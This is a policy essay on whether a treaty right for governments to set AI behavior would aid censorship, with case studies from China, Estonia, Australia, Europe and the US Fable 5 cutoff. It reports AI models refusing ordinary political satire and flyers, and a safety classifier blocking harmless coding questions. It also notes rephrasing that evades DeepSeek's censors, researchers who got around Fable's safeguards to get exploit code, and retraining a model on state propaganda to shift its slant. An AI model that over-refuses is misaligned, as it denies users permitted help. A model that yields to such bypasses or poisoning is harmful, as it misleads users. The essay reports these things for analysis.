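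DeepSeek blocked direct questions about strikes and independent unions, sometimes deleting an answer it had started. But when the researchers phrased their questions less politically, it gave detailed, practical advice about organizing. ChatGPT discussed everything freely but recommended contacting one group that had closed years earlier and another that operated from abroad. Gemini explained the Jasic case clearly but kept telling workers to consult a labor lawyer, whom many could not afford or trust.

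The comparison is qualitative and gives no refusal rates, so it cannot show how often each model would fail a worker. Gazzetta's *A Chinese AI censors by coordinates, not keywords* draws on hundreds of questions that the lab asked DeepSeek in Traditional Chinese in November 2025. The lab infers from the vanishing answers that one system drafts the reply and another controls whether the user sees it.

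If that is right, the Chinese government has a model with detailed knowledge of the country that withholds some of it from the public. A right to set AI behavior might not provide such a model. An American developer could add a filter for a foreign government fairly easily, but training a model on how local labor offices work takes data and effort. A treaty that only let states choose defaults would not oblige the developer to make that effort.

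### Influence without a request

Governments can also affect foreign models without asking for anything. In March 2026, the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). Researchers asked the models in English, from an Australian internet address, to write protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and institutions.

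The models refused 34 percent of these requests when the target was in Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand or Turkey, all of which enforce laws against criticizing the authorities. They refused 14 percent when the target was in Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom or the United States. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59 percent of the requests about the restrictive countries and 16 percent of the others. For Llama 4 Maverick, the figures were 30 percent and zero. Grok 4 Fast refused none.

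Some refusals cited the laws of countries far from where the users were. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, declined to criticize the king of Thailand, citing the country's lèse-majesté laws, which make insulting the monarchy a crime. But such explanations are unreliable, and the Oversight Board could not determine what caused the differences. When the researchers asked for opinions instead of flyers and poems, the models refused just as often for restrictive countries as for the others, 41 percent of the time. Taiwan, which protects free speech, had the fifth-highest refusal rate for flyers and poems, so domestic speech laws cannot fully explain the differences.

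One possible cause is the models' training data. *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a study in *Nature* that looked for material from China's state-coordinated media in a large open dataset used to train language models. Several American models could reproduce distinctive phrases from such material, which suggests they had been trained on it. The researchers then trained Meta's Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model that had been trained on little or none of this material, on 6,400 news examples scripted by the state. The retrained model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80 percent of the time. After 64,000 examples, it described China as democratic, whereas the original had called it an autocracy.

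The researchers could not repeat this experiment on proprietary models, so they asked those models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Claude Opus's answer was more favorable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English 88 percent of the time, and GPT-4o's was 84 percent of the time. A wider test with 6,051 prompts on 37 countries found a similar pattern in countries where the press is less free. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) also reports that every popular model it tested showed censorship bias in Chinese.

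As Osmonbekov notes, neither the *Nature* study nor the Oversight Board's shows that Beijing deliberately manipulated American models. But a government that controls its press gets some of this influence without trying, and it reaches users in other countries. This influence is too slow and imprecise to serve a censor well. A government cannot use old newspaper articles to change what a chatbot says about last week's protest, but it could do so with a binding right over system messages or filters.

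### What would a treaty add?

Without a treaty, a government that wants a compliant chatbot can regulate local developers, block foreign services, adapt an open-weight model or bargain with a provider. How much it would value a treaty right to set AI behavior depends on how well these options work.

China already gets most of what a right to set AI behavior would offer by regulating local developers. The right could become more valuable to China if the treaty left it dependent on foreign AI. Under the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, American and Chinese developers would face the same cap on training, so China could keep using its existing models without falling behind. Under Forethought's plan for a US-led project, China would not control the project that produced the best models, so it would have more reason to want a say over how they behave in China.

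A treaty would add more for Vietnam than for China. Vietnam's market is much smaller, so foreign developers can easily avoid its law by staying out. A treaty right to set AI behavior would remove that option.

A government can also block the companies that refuse. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2025* (2025) estimates that 69 percent of internet users live in countries where political, social or religious content was blocked online. A government doesn't need to develop the blocking technology itself. Leaked documents confirmed that a Chinese company had exported the system behind the Great Firewall to other countries, including Myanmar.

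A country that blocks a model keeps out its unwelcome answers but also loses its help with programming, medicine and everything else. A right to set the model's behavior would spare a government that choice. This might matter a lot to a government that blocks reluctantly. It would matter less to Russia, which is trying to isolate its internet from the rest of the world and would have to trust the United States not to withdraw the service. Sanctions limit Iran's access to American models, so a say over how they behave would be useless to Iran unless the treaty also guaranteed that American companies could serve the country. The United States would probably resist that guarantee, as it resisted the right of access in Dubai.

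Open-weight models offer more independence. Once a government has downloaded one, no foreign company can take it away, and the *Nature* study suggests that changing its political slant takes only a few thousand training examples. That experiment used an old and fairly small model, and the results Osmonbekov describes do not show whether the training damaged the model's other abilities. But it took far fewer resources than building a model from scratch.

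A government that adapts a Chinese model may inherit Beijing's restrictions along with the model's abilities. Vietnam, which disputes parts of the South China Sea with China, would presumably want to remove some of these restrictions. Developers may also stop publishing strong open-weight models. The UAE seems to take this risk seriously. In July 2026, the Emirati company G42 joined an alliance for open and secure AI started by the chip company Nvidia, and G42's chief executive called open frontier models "essential", according to Combs (2026), in *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*. A treaty right to set AI behavior would add most to what governments can already do with open models if the best closed models were far better than anything they could download. The right would lose much of its value if a cap on training let open models catch up.

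Bargaining can produce a better model than adaptation, but the provider can refuse and the US government can intervene. OpenAI says it developed the Stargate UAE agreement in close coordination with the US government. A treaty would make such arrangements binding and extend them to poorer governments that could not offer the same capital and energy that helped the UAE get its agreement.

It is hard to know how many governments have tried to bargain. Platforms publish figures on removal requests, but the Oversight Board found it unclear how AI companies handle similar pressure. It urged them to disclose government requests that affect their models' output. The UAE's talks became public only because people who knew about them spoke to a journalist.

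### Ways around the controls

Jailbreaks and locally run models weaken all of these controls. The China Media Project notes that developers cannot update a model once someone else hosts it. A local copy of DeepSeek therefore misses recent events and the Communist Party's latest guidance on how to discuss them.

Albergotti expects governments to find AI models much harder to control than social media. Some open models are becoming small enough to run on smartphones, and dissidents could distribute versions that question their country's rulers. A treaty right that covered only foreign providers' services would not apply to models running on private devices. To restrict those models too, a government would need its treaty partners to stop publishing open-weight models, which is a far larger concession than giving it a say over default settings.

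Censorship can still work when some people evade it. Gazzetta stresses that getting useful answers from DeepSeek took time, persistence and an understanding of what the system would block. A researcher has these, but a factory worker with unpaid wages probably does not, and repeated attempts might attract the authorities' attention. If most people accept the default answer, controlling it is still valuable to a censor. Evasion reduces the value of the right most for a government that mainly worries about a small group of determined opponents.

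### Which autocracies would gain most?

In the model of who joins a treaty, v is the value of the right to a government. The outside options can be written into it as

v = r − o

where r is the value of a foreign frontier model that behaves as the government wishes, and o is the value of the best substitute it could arrange without the right. The example below sets r at 10 for three imaginary autocracies and the common benefits of the treaty, a, at 5. As before, a government joins if a + v is at least as large as its cost of joining, c. All the numbers are invented.

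| Type of autocracy | Best substitute (o) | Value of the right (v) | Cost of joining (c) | Joins without the right? | Joins with the right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has strong models of its own | 9 | 1 | 12 | No | No |
| Rich but dependent on foreign models | 7 | 3 | 7 | No | Yes |
| Poor and dependent on foreign models | 4 | 6 | 2 | Yes | Yes |

The poor government values the right to set AI behavior most, because it has neither strong developers nor much to bargain with. But it would already join for the common benefits, so the right only gives it a new tool for censorship. The government with its own strong models resembles China, and the right is worth far too little to make up for what it would lose by joining.

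The right changes only the decision of the rich, dependent government, whose position is similar to the UAE's. This result depends on how much such a government can get by bargaining. If a deal with a provider raised the value of its best substitute from 7 to 8.5, the right would be worth only 1.5. Joining would then have benefits of 6.5 and drawbacks of 7, so the government would stay out. The five-year agreement that G42's subsidiary signed with OpenAI in November may have had this effect, if it includes any say over how the models behave.

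## Would democracies value the right?

Democracies have pressed AI companies to change their products since at least March 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. ChatGPT went offline in Italy for about four weeks and came back with an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data. Other democratic governments have since wanted chatbots to speak better Estonian, avoid sexual conversations with children and stop editing photographs to make people appear undressed. They have mostly relied on contracts and ordinary laws, so it is unclear how much a treaty right to set AI behavior would add.

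### Estonia's school tutor

In February 2025, Estonia's government agreed with OpenAI to give secondary-school students and teachers a version of ChatGPT made for education, starting with the 10th and 11th grades (OpenAI 2025). The national program, AI Leap, also uses Google's Gemini.

Estonia mainly wanted to change the model so it would stop handing over answers. Ivo Visak, who runs AI Leap, complained to the e-Governance Academy, an Estonian foundation, that ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini "all want to give you the full answer". The Estonian app asks questions instead. In an example from the Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*, a student asks about the chemical properties of metals and the app responds, "What do you already know about this topic?"

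Estonia also wanted a model suited to the country. Only about a million people speak Estonian, so the Estonian Language Institute helps refine the models' language and cultural accuracy, according to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*. Researchers at the University of Tartu worked with OpenAI on the questioning style. According to Apolitical, a network for public servants, Estonia treated two conditions as non-negotiable: OpenAI may not train its models on students' conversations, and the app must detect warning signs in a chat and steer the student toward Estonian support services.

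None of this changes any facts, and it seems to have required fairly little engineering. OpenAI's *The Future Starts in This Room* mentions prompts customized to Estonian teaching and culture, which suggests that much of the adaptation comes from standing instructions. The education minister said in an interview summarized by Fintech Baltic that about half of the country's 20,000 upper-secondary students were using the platform by May 2026. According to the program itself, students in a ten-school pilot reported liking and trusting the app more. A 12-month randomized trial with roughly 20,000 students should give better evidence.

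The agreement covers one app for schools, and a student who wants the answer can open ordinary ChatGPT instead. A behavior-setting right could make the questioning style the default for every user under 18 in Estonia, whichever company's model they used. A treaty would then give Estonia something its contract does not, although parents and students might object.

Other countries may want similar help. OpenAI is exploring localization pilots with some of them and says most governments care more about adapting the best available model than about building one from scratch. OpenAI sells such adaptations, so it has a reason to say this.

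### Programs for language and culture

Taiwan's interest in local models is partly political. In October 2023, its national research academy, Academia Sinica, withdrew an experimental chatbot that had said its nationality was Chinese and its national day was October 1, which is China's. The government-backed TAIDE project trains Meta's open-weight Llama models further on Taiwanese material written in traditional characters. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026) groups Taiwan with Chile as countries that invest heavily in homegrown open-source models to gain cultural autonomy.

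Taiwan therefore cares about what a model says on a contested political question, and would presumably want American models to answer it correctly too. China would want them to say the opposite. A right that applied only to users in each state's territory could satisfy both, but Taiwan might not be able to claim it, because most countries do not recognize Taiwan as a state and it is usually left out of treaties.

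South Korea has chosen to build its own models. In 2025 its science ministry picked five teams, most of them led by large companies, to develop national foundation models with public support. In January 2026 it dropped Naver, the country's biggest search company, partly because Naver's model used a component trained by the Chinese company Alibaba. The ministry evidently cared where a model's parameters came from as well as how good its Korean was. A say over how foreign models behave would not change where their parameters come from.

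In the Netherlands, a model suited to the local language did not satisfy some critics, who wanted a powerful one. TNO, a Dutch research organization, started the GPT-NL project with public-sector partners in 2023 to build a model from high-quality Dutch content while respecting copyright. After the United States cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, some Dutch commentators used the news to attack GPT-NL's presumed performance, according to Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright*.

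### Rules against harmful output

Australia regulates AI companions, chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner, to protect children. Since March 2026, industry codes registered by the country's online safety regulator have required companies that offer these chatbots to keep sexual material and content encouraging self-harm or suicide away from minors. Companies must check users' ages if their chatbots can produce such material. Breaches of the codes, which rest on the Online Safety Act, can lead to fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars.

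Britain and the European Union acted against Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, after users of the social network X got it to undress women and some children in photographs. On January 12, 2026, the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation under Britain's own Online Safety Act into whether X had failed to protect people from illegal content. Two weeks later, the European Commission began proceedings under the Digital Services Act, which obliges large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create.

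In mid-January, X had already announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and that X would block the generation of such images in countries where they were illegal. Regulators were only partly responsible, since there was also a public outcry and Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok. But X changed Grok's behavior country by country to fit local law, which is much of what a treaty right would require.

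In November 2025, French prosecutors added Holocaust denial, which is a crime in France, to an existing investigation of X after Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were designed for disinfection. A French government with a right to set AI behavior could ask for the correct history as a default. Few people would call that censorship, but the government would be using the same legal power as one that prescribes a false history.

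India requires platforms to label synthetic audio, images and video so that people know when AI made them. The requirement does not cover a chatbot's written answers. It took effect on February 20, 2026, through amendments to rules under India's existing information technology law. The amendments also cut the time platforms have to remove unlawful content after an order from a court or the government from 36 hours to three. That gives companies very little time to question an order, and critics fear that they will remove lawful speech to be safe. India counts as a democracy on EIU's index but not on V-Dem's.

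### The US order on ideological bias

The United States has shown that a democracy can also want influence over a model's politics. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral." The models must give accurate answers, acknowledge uncertainty and not favor dogmas. The order's main example of a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion.

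Agencies write the principles into their procurement contracts and can charge a supplier for the cost of shutting down a model that breaks them. The order cautions against regulating models in the private market, so companies can sell any model they like to other customers. Still, the administration names one political outlook as the problem, so it is not obviously asking for neutrality. This is some evidence against the assumption that only authoritarian governments care about a model's political slant.

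### How much would a treaty add to domestic law?

The table shows how each government went about changing AI behavior and what a treaty right might have added. The last column is inference.

| Government | Route | What a treaty right might add |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | Agreement with OpenAI | Defaults outside the school app, and a promise that outlasts the contract |
| Taiwan | Further training of open-weight models | Similar changes to closed models, if Taiwan could claim the right |
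| South Korea | Support for domestic developers | Little, because it wants independence |
| Australia | Codes under online safety law | Some hold on companies that would rather leave than comply |
| Britain and the EU | Platform law | Little, because companies want to stay in these markets |
| India | Rules for online platforms | Control over written answers before users see them |
| United States | Federal purchasing | Almost nothing, because it can deal with its own companies |

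Domestic law works best for large markets. X would lose a lot by leaving the European Union, and fines under the Digital Services Act can reach 6 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. The European Commission seems content with its powers. Euronews (2026) reported that the Commission responded to the June cutoff by saying the EU's existing laws on cybersecurity and AI could help it manage the risks on its own terms.

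Laws do leave gaps. Ofcom found that Britain's Online Safety Act did not let it investigate images created with the standalone Grok app, because the Act covers only some kinds of chatbot. In February 2026 the British government announced that it would extend the Act to all chatbots. Parliament could close such a gap without other countries' consent, so it gives Britain little reason to want a treaty.

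Free-expression guarantees reduce the value of the right further. Under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a government may restrict speech only through law, for a listed purpose, and only as far as is necessary in a democratic society. A court would probably strike down an order requiring chatbots to praise the prime minister, and a treaty clause would not change that. The parts of the right most useful for censorship are therefore worth almost nothing to a government that obeys its courts. Such a government could still use the right for local language, school curricula, privacy and libel, but it can already handle most of these by law or contract.

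American constitutional law also makes the right harder to supply, because the right depends on the United States making its developers adapt models for other countries. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the US Supreme Court held that a treaty cannot override constitutional protections. If judges regard a developer's choices about a model's answers as speech, American companies could challenge an order to build a version for a foreign government. They may not want to challenge requests about dialects and school tutors, so the democracies' requests would be the least likely to end up in court.

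### Nineteen days without Fable

What democracies say when they lose all access to a model is a rough test of their priorities. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a program that uses AI to find and fix weaknesses in software.

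Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models. The order covered those inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government cited national security but gave no specifics. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone but kept its older models running.

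The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from China, could do the same things. Anthropic was a party to the dispute, but it named the models it had tested, so others could check its claim.

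Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend lobbying the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, described the matter as one of military strength, telling reporters that the most capable models now help decide who wins wars (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*).

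Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was milder. "Nobody has done anything wrong in the situation," he said, but Canada would be wrong not to "build out and diversify". *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (Gillies and Ma, 2026) reports that he linked this to his wider effort to make Canada less dependent on trade with the United States.

The following week, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. He called it a "good thing" that Washington recognized the dangers of frontier models, but criticized the order as "strictly nationalist" and pleaded for continued access, according to Newsday (2026). As a fallback, he promised more money for French AI. The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let selected countries or companies use advanced American models, mainly to strengthen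 their cyber defenses. Macron expected progress within weeks and argued that wider access was in Washington's interest too, according to Stargardter (*At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*).

The Dutch far-right leader Geert Wilders wrote that he wanted his Fable 5 back and called for faster work on Dutch models. Bart Groothuis, a liberal Dutch member of the European Parliament, said Europe needed its own language models and open-weight models "or face digital colonization", according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*.

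Leaders of other democracies wanted much the same. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz thought the technology's potential "should be available for all countries", The National (2026) reported. Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi asked for "broad and inclusive" access, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). Bertuzzi's *AI takes centre stage at G7* (2026) reports that a European Commission spokesperson challenged anyone to find a more trusted partner than Europe.

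### Access came first

None of the seven French, British and Dutch politicians whose reactions Rennolds (2026) collected in *'Wake-up call'* asked for a say in how the models behave. They ranged from centrists to the far right, and nearly all complained about dependence on foreign technology or called for stronger AI at home. None mentioned how the models portray their countries or whether the models reflect their values.

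This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because people who have just lost access to something will talk about access, and only one of the seven (Benjamin Haddad, France's minister for Europe) held a government post. If Washington had instead ordered Anthropic to change how Fable described the European Union, the same politicians would have talked about behavior. The episode shows that these democracies care a lot about supply, but not that they are indifferent to how AI behaves.

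The closest thing to a demand about model behavior at the G7 came from a company that sells AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman urged the leaders to take charge of AI governance and proposed an international forum to agree on testing standards. But he wanted common standards, whereas a right to set AI behavior would let each country choose its own rules for how models behave.

Some governments also acted. Tom's Hardware reports that France cited the cutoff when it announced that it would replace the American data company Palantir with a domestic supplier. Nine days before the order, the European Commission had proposed laws to strengthen Europe's cloud, chip and AI industries, with a target of €422 billion in investment over ten years. The Commission has not settled how to pay for this, and its proposal would apply a strong sovereignty standard to only about 10 percent of cloud contracts, according to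 Nolan. The plan is aimed at data centers and chips, which a right to set AI behavior would not provide.

Macron also said that democracies ultimately want to keep advanced AI away from authoritarian regimes. If other leaders agree, a treaty that guaranteed every member access to foreign models would bother them for reasons unrelated to censorship, and some might value a right less if their rivals got it too.

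### How access came back

On June 26 the US government allowed a set of American organizations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, and Fable 5 was back for users worldwide on July 1. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

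Foreign partners had to wait longer for Mythos. The original order also shut out cyber defenders from allied countries, as Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out. On July 2, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) described the administration as still blocking allies from the most powerful models. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, and by then Anthropic had a newer version that the agency could not use, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

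In late September, the White House asked American developers to stop giving the UK AI Security Institute early access to new models, arguing that the United States should be the first to test American products. It dropped the request in October, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), which cites the British and American press. This was the second time in four months that Britain, one of Washington's closest allies, had lost access it was counting on and then regained it.

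These reversals make any American promise about AI less valuable, including a promise to let other countries set how models behave. A binding treaty would be harder to reverse than a letter from the Commerce Department, but it would still rely on the same government to carry it out.

### What drives AI sovereignty?

Experts came to a similar view of priorities at a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment and Stanford University held on June 17, five days after the order. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a Stanford FSI memo on the workshop and the two institutions' research, says countries seek AI sovereignty mainly to manage their dependence on foreign suppliers, including the risk that those suppliers extract most of the value, and to get AI suited to local contexts.

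The second wish, for locally suitable AI, is close to what a right to set AI behavior would offer, so the memo gives the right's defenders some support. But the countries it describes plan to meet both wishes by other means. They seek guaranteed access to foreign models and chips, and build domestic capacity in case that access fails, often with cheaper models that work in several languages. Local suitability here also includes price and language coverage, and control over default answers would not make a model cheaper.

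Stanford HAI's article puts the goals in a similar order. Governments most prominently cite national security and economic competitiveness, although many also want regulatory oversight and AI that reflects local culture, language and values. Britain's £500 million Sovereign AI Unit is meant to serve growth and security.

The workshop also considered a bargain much like the proposed treaty, in which the United States would guarantee access to frontier AI in return for commitments on safety and security. This seemed most workable with countries that have something Washington wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy. But the experts said that many countries do not regard the United States as a credible long-term partner, and that warnings about catastrophic risk do little to persuade governments that worry more about jobs and development. A poorer democracy might therefore value money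 or access more than any say over how a chatbot behaves, and might see no reason to accept limits on frontier AI.

The evidence suggests that rich democracies most value secure access, which is closely tied to defense, followed by the capacity to build and run AI at home. Money matters to them mostly as a cost. A right to set AI behavior ranks well below these, except perhaps for countries with small languages or a disputed identity. This ranking is an inference from public statements, budgets and expert opinions, some given within days of a crisis. A much better test would be to ask officials directly to rank the benefits and say what they would give up for each.

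### When would the right be worth more?

Democracies would value the right more if they came to fear that the supplier's government would change the models they use. Fable 5's return is a small example. Working closely with the US government, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier, a separate program that blocks risky requests. It stops the technique described in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. A French programmer who asks an innocent question about a bug may now get an answer from an older model instead of Fable, because of a settlement between an American company and Washington in which France had no part.

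A behavior-setting right would probably not help that programmer, because a treaty meant to prevent dangerous AI would hardly let each member loosen the safeguards against hacking. The right could, however, protect other countries from politically motivated changes to AI models. The 2025 order on ideological bias covers only federal purchases, but developers may find it cheaper to train one model that satisfies the government than to maintain two. Users in Denmark would then get a model built to fit the American administration's idea of neutrality. A future order could go further and specify how companies' models should describe, for example, the status of Greenland.

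A defensive right of this kind could let a state refuse changes that a foreign government had ordered, without giving it the power critics fear, to order changes of its own. Democracies could use the right without violating their own free-expression rules, and a censor would gain much less from it than from that power. The United States would have to give up some influence over its own companies, which may be the hardest part to negotiate.

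The treaty could also make the right more valuable by closing off alternatives. Under a strict cap on training, South Korea might have to keep its national models small, though Taiwan could probably continue adapting existing models, which takes far less computing power. Small democracies that matter little to AI companies would gain more than large ones. OpenAI treats Estonia as a showcase for AI in schools, but a country that offers neither good publicity nor large investments like the UAE's may get less attention from its supplier.

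A small calculation shows how access and behavior interact. Suppose a democracy uses a foreign frontier model and has a weaker one at home to fall back on. Let q be the chance that the supplier's government cuts off access, L the loss if it does, and t the gain from local adaptation beyond what the country can already get through laws and contracts. Then

value of guaranteed access = qL

value of the right without guaranteed access = (1 − q)t

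The right's value is multiplied by 1 − q because a say over a model is useless once the model is gone. With invented values of 0.1 for q, 6 for L and 0.5 for t, guaranteed access alone is worth 0.6 and the right alone is worth 0.45. Together they are worth 1.1, slightly more than the sum of 1.05, because guaranteed access also makes the right more dependable.

Now suppose there is also a 20 percent chance that the supplier's government makes the model worse for this country, lowering its value by 5, and that the right would prevent this. The expected loss is 1, so the right is now worth 0.9 × (0.5 + 1), or 1.35. The value of guaranteed access falls to 0.1 × (6 − 1), or 0.5, because the model it secures is less useful. In the earlier example with ten states, a right worth 1.35 would bring in one more democracy.

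## Would granting the right make repression look legitimate?

Legitimation happens when people come to accept a use of power as rightful. A government that makes a chatbot refuse questions about a massacre withholds the same facts with or without a treaty, but critics fear that a treaty would lead others to see the refusal as rightful.

Granting the right could make repression look legitimate in three ways. A censoring government could defend its orders as the exercise of a treaty right that other states had agreed to. The AI company that carried out those orders could excuse itself by citing an obligation instead of defending a business decision. And the treaty could help establish a norm that states are entitled to control what AI tells people, and that norm might spread to countries that never joined.

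### What Article 19 allows

International law already limits government control over information. More than 170 states are parties to the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), a UN treaty whose Article 19 protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers". Because this includes receiving information, Article 19 protects a person who asks a chatbot a question, whether or not the chatbot itself has a right to free speech.

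Governments may restrict this freedom, but a restriction has to pass three tests. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) explains how the experts who monitor the Covenant interpret them:

- A law must provide for the restriction. It has to be public and precise, and it can't give officials unlimited discretion.
- The restriction must protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals. No other purpose counts.
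- It must be necessary and proportionate. The government has to use the least intrusive measure that would work and show a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat.

The committee's comments do not bind states, but lawyers treat them as the leading interpretation of the Covenant.

Making a chatbot default to the local dialect hardly restricts anything. Removing a libelous claim about a private person could pass all three tests. An order not to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre would almost certainly fail, because the committee says governments may not stop an information system from publishing material just because the material criticizes the government or the political system. The committee also objects to laws against insulting monarchs and heads of state. It applies the same tests to search engines, so they presumably cover chatbots too.

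Secrecy can be enough to make a restriction unlawful. If a ministry sends a company a confidential list of banned topics and the company puts it in a hidden system message, users can't find out what the rule is. Article 2 of the Covenant also entitles people to a remedy when a state violates their rights, but a user who doesn't know something is missing has no reason to ask for one.

Some requests from democracies could also fail. In a Canadian case, the committee found that a ban on advertising in one language, meant to protect speakers of another, was unnecessary if less restrictive measures would work. It also opposes laws that punish opinions about historical facts, which casts doubt on some bans on Holocaust denial. A default that gives the correct history is easier to defend than a ban because it punishes nobody and users can still dispute it.

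Article 4 of the Covenant lets a government suspend some of its obligations, including much of Article 19, when an officially proclaimed emergency threatens the life of the nation. The government may go only as far as the situation strictly requires and must immediately inform the other parties. This matters because governments' desire for control can grow quickly during unrest, as the surveillance trade showed.

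### If the two treaties conflict

Suppose Vietnam, a party to the Covenant, joined the AI treaty and ordered foreign chatbots to praise the Communist Party. The AI treaty would let Vietnam set defaults but would not require this one. Vietnam could comply with both treaties by using its new right only in ways that Article 19 of the Covenant allows. Lawyers generally try to reconcile treaties in this way, so Vietnam's order could still violate the Covenant.

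The country where the AI company is based would be in a harder position, because the right would create a duty for it. If the United States made a company carry out the order, it might be helping Vietnam violate the Covenant, but refusing might violate the AI treaty. Under general international law, a state that knowingly helps another commit a wrongful act can share responsibility for it. But under Article 2 of the Covenant, a state's own duties cover people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction", and the United States has long argued that this excludes people abroad.

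No simple rule settles such conflicts. A legal commentary on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, *Article 30. Application of successive treaties relating to the same subject matter*, attributes the difficulty to international law's lack of a central legislator and a full hierarchy of norms. When the same states have joined two incompatible treaties, Article 30 gives priority to the later one. Read literally, this rule could let an AI treaty weaken Article 19 among its members. Human rights lawyers would object that governments owe their Article 19 duties to people and can't release each other from them. They could also dispute whether the two treaties have the same subject.

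Article 5 of the Covenant is only a partial safeguard. It prevents a government from reading the Covenant as implying a right to restrict freedoms more than it allows, but it doesn't cancel a power that comes from another treaty. The AI treaty would need its own clause making the right to set AI behavior subject to Article 19.

Even that would have to bind states that have not accepted Article 19. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but never ratified it, and the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia never joined, so the AI treaty would not conflict with any earlier promise by these three governments under the Covenant. China is one of the two countries at the AI frontier, and the other two are the Gulf states that might reach it. The legal protection is therefore weakest in some of the autocracies whose restraint matters most.

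Legal cover would therefore help a government more in answering critics than in court. Its foreign ministry could cite the AI treaty, and critics would have to explain why Article 19 still applied, or why it should apply to a state that never accepted it.

### Why dictatorships sign the Convention Against Torture

The best evidence on what repressive governments gain from treaties comes from the UN Convention Against Torture, which took effect in 1987. It requires members to make torture a crime and to prosecute or extradite suspected torturers they find on their territory. Many dictatorships that practice torture have signed it. Researchers found that dictatorships with more torture were more likely to join.

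Vreeland (2008), in *Political Institutions and Human Rights*, attributes this to opposition parties. When a dictator legalizes several parties, people become less sure what they can safely say, some say more than the government will tolerate, and the government tortures more people. The parties also have enough influence to demand concessions, and signing the convention is a small one. A dictator who bans all other parties faces less open dissent and less pressure to sign, and may not want signing to weaken the fear he relies on.

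Vreeland studied 119 dictatorships between 1985 and 1996. Of the 46 that signed the treaty, 29 (63 percent) had several legal parties, although multiparty dictatorships made up only 43 percent of the yearly observations before signing. After he accounted for other differences, multiparty dictatorships were two to three times as likely as other dictatorships to sign in a given year. They also tortured more than the others did. In Cameroon, for example, the average torture score rose from 2.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale after the government legalized parties. Once Vreeland included parties in his full analysis, the level of torture no longer had a statistically significant effect on signing.

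On this account, the signature is aimed mainly at a domestic audience, though foreign approval can still play a part. Vreeland cites research showing that international pressure contributed to Chile's decision to join under Augusto Pinochet, who signed in 1987, the same year he legalized political parties. Signing proved riskier than it looked, since British and Spanish courts used the convention's provisions against him a decade later.

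Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011), in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?*, propose almost the opposite motive. They argue that some dictators sign because they do not intend to comply and want their opponents to know it. A leader who signs and keeps torturing risks prosecution if he loses power. Only a leader determined to stay would accept that risk, so his opponents conclude that he will fight hard to keep power, and they do less to remove him. Economists call this a costly signal, an action that is informative because its consequences would deter a weaker person from imitating it.

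Hollyer and Rosendorff's data cover 129 authoritarian regimes over the same years, counting each leader's time in office as a separate regime. Regimes that later signed were about 15 percentage points more likely to have the worst score on one measure of torture, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Hollyer and Rosendorff also dispute Vreeland's conclusion that political parties account for the link between torture and signing. Parties and torture tend to occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

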